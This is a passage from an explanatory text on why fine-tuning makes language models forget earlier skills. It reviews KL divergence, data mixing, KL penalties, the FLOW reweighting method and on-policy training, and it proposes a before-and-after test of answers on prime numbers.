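Another approach is to measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model's answers overall. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that models forgot more when their answers on the new task had moved further from the original model's. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) ln [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

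π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives to answer y for prompt x, and π(y | x) is the probability after fine-tuning. The formula multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between the two by the original probability, then adds up the results for all answers. The divergence is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and it grows when answers that used to be likely become much less likely. The researchers averaged it over prompts from the new task.

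They first studied this in a small network that recognized handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network could label an even digit with any even number, so there were many ways to do the new task perfectly. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it.

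The relationship was weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, then tested it on six other benchmarks, none of which tested arithmetic. The divergence explained 71% of the variation in this experiment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.96 when it presents this finding, but that figure comes from the image network.

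Chen, Razin and colleagues found a looser connection, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across their models, tasks and training methods. A straight-line fit would therefore account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In one comparison, a small Llama model lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39.3 but only 28.9 points at a divergence of 48.4. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

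The divergence can also be small when the answer to a yes/no question reverses. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a 55% probability for 17077. The divergence is about 0.01 if fine-tuning lowers this probability to 48%, and about 0.98 if fine-tuning lowers it to 5%. Under greedy decoding, the answer changes from "Yes" to "No" in both cases. A model could therefore reverse its answers on a whole test of primes while staying very close to the original by this measure.

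Divergence is more useful as a warning during training than as a forecast before it, because a developer can't measure it until fine-tuning has started. Measuring it requires only prompts from the new task, so the developer doesn't have to guess which old skills are at risk.

### Mixing in old data and limiting the change

One of the oldest remedies is to mix earlier data into the new training. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions, and the model's scores on some standard language tests fell. Researchers called such losses an "alignment tax". OpenAI reduced them by also training the model on ordinary pre-training text during this stage.

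Ordinary text rarely contains questions about whether a number is prime, so it would do little to preserve the model's default answer to them. A developer could add such questions but would have to include both primes and composites, because a set made only of primes could teach the model to say "Yes" to everything.

Another common remedy, mostly in reinforcement learning, is a penalty for moving away from the original model. The model then maximizes

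average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where a larger β keeps it closer to the original. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained models with β at 0.05 and at zero. The models forgot about equally little either way, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, and their models also forgot little after reinforcement learning. Something else about reinforcement learning must therefore have protected most of these models. A penalty might still help in supervised fine-tuning, which neither comparison tested.

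A developer can also give less weight to training examples that would change the model most. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) propose a method called FLOW that does this without any of the original training data. The original model's loss on example i, written ℓᵢ, shows how unlikely it found the answer. The example then gets the weight

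wᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ/τ)

where τ is the median loss. An example with zero loss has a weight of 1, one with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median loss has a weight of 0.05.

The clearest results come from image recognition. Ordinary fine-tuning on new collections of images lowered the accuracy of the network ResNet-18 on its original test from 69.8% to 19.6%. FLOW lowered it only to 65.2%, but accuracy on the new images was 83.9%, compared with 89.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. When Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems, FLOW preserved 5.4% more accuracy on general tests than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the model's score on the mathematics test GSM8K was 0.8% lower.

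These results suggest that examples unlike the model's own writing cause much of the forgetting, which fits the earlier finding on safety training. They don't show whether such examples disturb parameters that the model uses for arithmetic or teach it to imitate a different kind of text. FLOW could also make it harder to change a model's tone. A very warm reply is unlikely under a formal model, so FLOW would give it little weight in training, even though the developer wants the model to learn it.

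### Training on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just written. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested whether this explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They compared three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written before training began, and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The table shows how many points two small models lost on average on the other tasks.

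| Model and new task | Larger model's answers | Model's own earlier answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

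Training the model on its own earlier answers did not prevent large losses. But supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of every pass through the data. They did about as well on the new task as with the larger model's answers, or better. It therefore seems to matter that the answers are updated as the model changes.

Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using different experiments. A form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers but never penalized wrong ones still caused little forgetting. A method that penalized wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the source of the answers matters more than whether wrong ones are penalized.

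The divergence helps explain why. Suppose the small network is shown a 4 and gives a 50% probability to "4", 30% to "8" and 20% to "7". On the even-or-odd task, both "4" and "8" are correct. Reinforcement learning can divide the 20% on "7" between the two correct answers in proportion to their probabilities, raising "4" to 62.5% and "8" to 37.5%. Supervised fine-tuning might instead teach the network to answer "8" every time, which is also correct but much further from its original probabilities. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose training labels as close as possible to the network's own answers, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

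Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting in a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues when the new task was very different from anything the model already did. In most of these experiments, a program could check whether an answer was right, but a program can't check warmth that way. OpenAI's rewards for a personality and for users' approval had side effects even though the models were learning from their own answers. If training rewards short replies, the model will learn to leave out its working, whether it or someone else wrote the replies.

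### Adding arithmetic to the training data

A developer worried about arithmetic can add arithmetic problems to the training data. Gangwar and colleagues also added their generated arithmetic problems to the general instructions they used to train GPT2-Large, a small model from 2019. The model's score on MAWPS, a collection of simple word problems, rose from 30.3% to 43.3%. Its GSM8K score rose only from 15.0% to 16.3%, probably because GSM8K problems need more planning.

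With the extra arithmetic, the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 19.04% to 18.03%, and its score on the strict version of an instruction-following test fell slightly. Both differences are small enough that chance could explain part of them. Practice at calculation also did not replace examples of broader reasoning. When Gangwar and colleagues removed a tenth of the general instructions to make room for the arithmetic, the GSM8K score dropped to 12.6%, lower than without any arithmetic data.

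Mathematical data can do much more damage when it makes up the whole training set. When Chen, Razin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama 3.1 8B the Countdown puzzle, the model's win rate against GPT-4 in a conversation test fell from 41.6% to zero. When they used reinforcement learning on the same puzzle instead, the win rate was 42.0%.

Adding arithmetic examples to training should help most if fine-tuning has weakened the model's ability to calculate. It would help less if the model has stopped writing out its steps, unless the examples include them. Gangwar and colleagues' problems covered the four basic operations, fractions and percentages. Practice at division could make trial division more reliable, but it would not correct a model that answers "No" to every question about primes without dividing.

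### A test before and after fine-tuning

The remedies address different causes, so a developer needs to find out which cause is responsible. The most direct way is to run the same test before and after fine-tuning. The test should contain equal numbers of primes and composites, scored separately, and many of the composites should have no small factors.

Each number should appear in several wordings, some formal and some chatty. Some should ask whether the number is composite, to check whether the model favours the word "No". The model should answer every question once in a single word and once with room to write out its working. A separate set of bare sums and divisions would measure calculation on its own. The table shows how a developer might interpret the results.

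| Change after fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Scores fall on primes and rise on composites, or the reverse | The default answer has changed |
| Answers get shorter, and accuracy returns when the model writes out its steps | The model has stopped writing out its working |
| Bare sums and divisions get worse under every wording | The training has weakened the model's arithmetic |
| Accuracy falls much more with chatty wording than with formal wording | The model is imitating a less accurate kind of page |

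Two or more explanations can apply at once, and some patterns of answers fit more than one. For example, mistakes in division can look like a new default answer, though giving the model the divisions on their own would help to tell the two apart.

Finding out whether friendly data causes the change requires training several copies of the model. But a developer who only wants to know whether one copy is ready for release should test that copy, because users will never see the others.

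A calculator or a code tool can avoid most of these problems, but only if the model uses it. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time with a tool and 50% of the time without one. If it calls the tool for 95% of questions, its accuracy is about 97%. If fine-tuning for brevity lowers that share to 60%, its accuracy falls to about 79%, although the tool works as well as before. So the test should also measure how often the model calls its tools.
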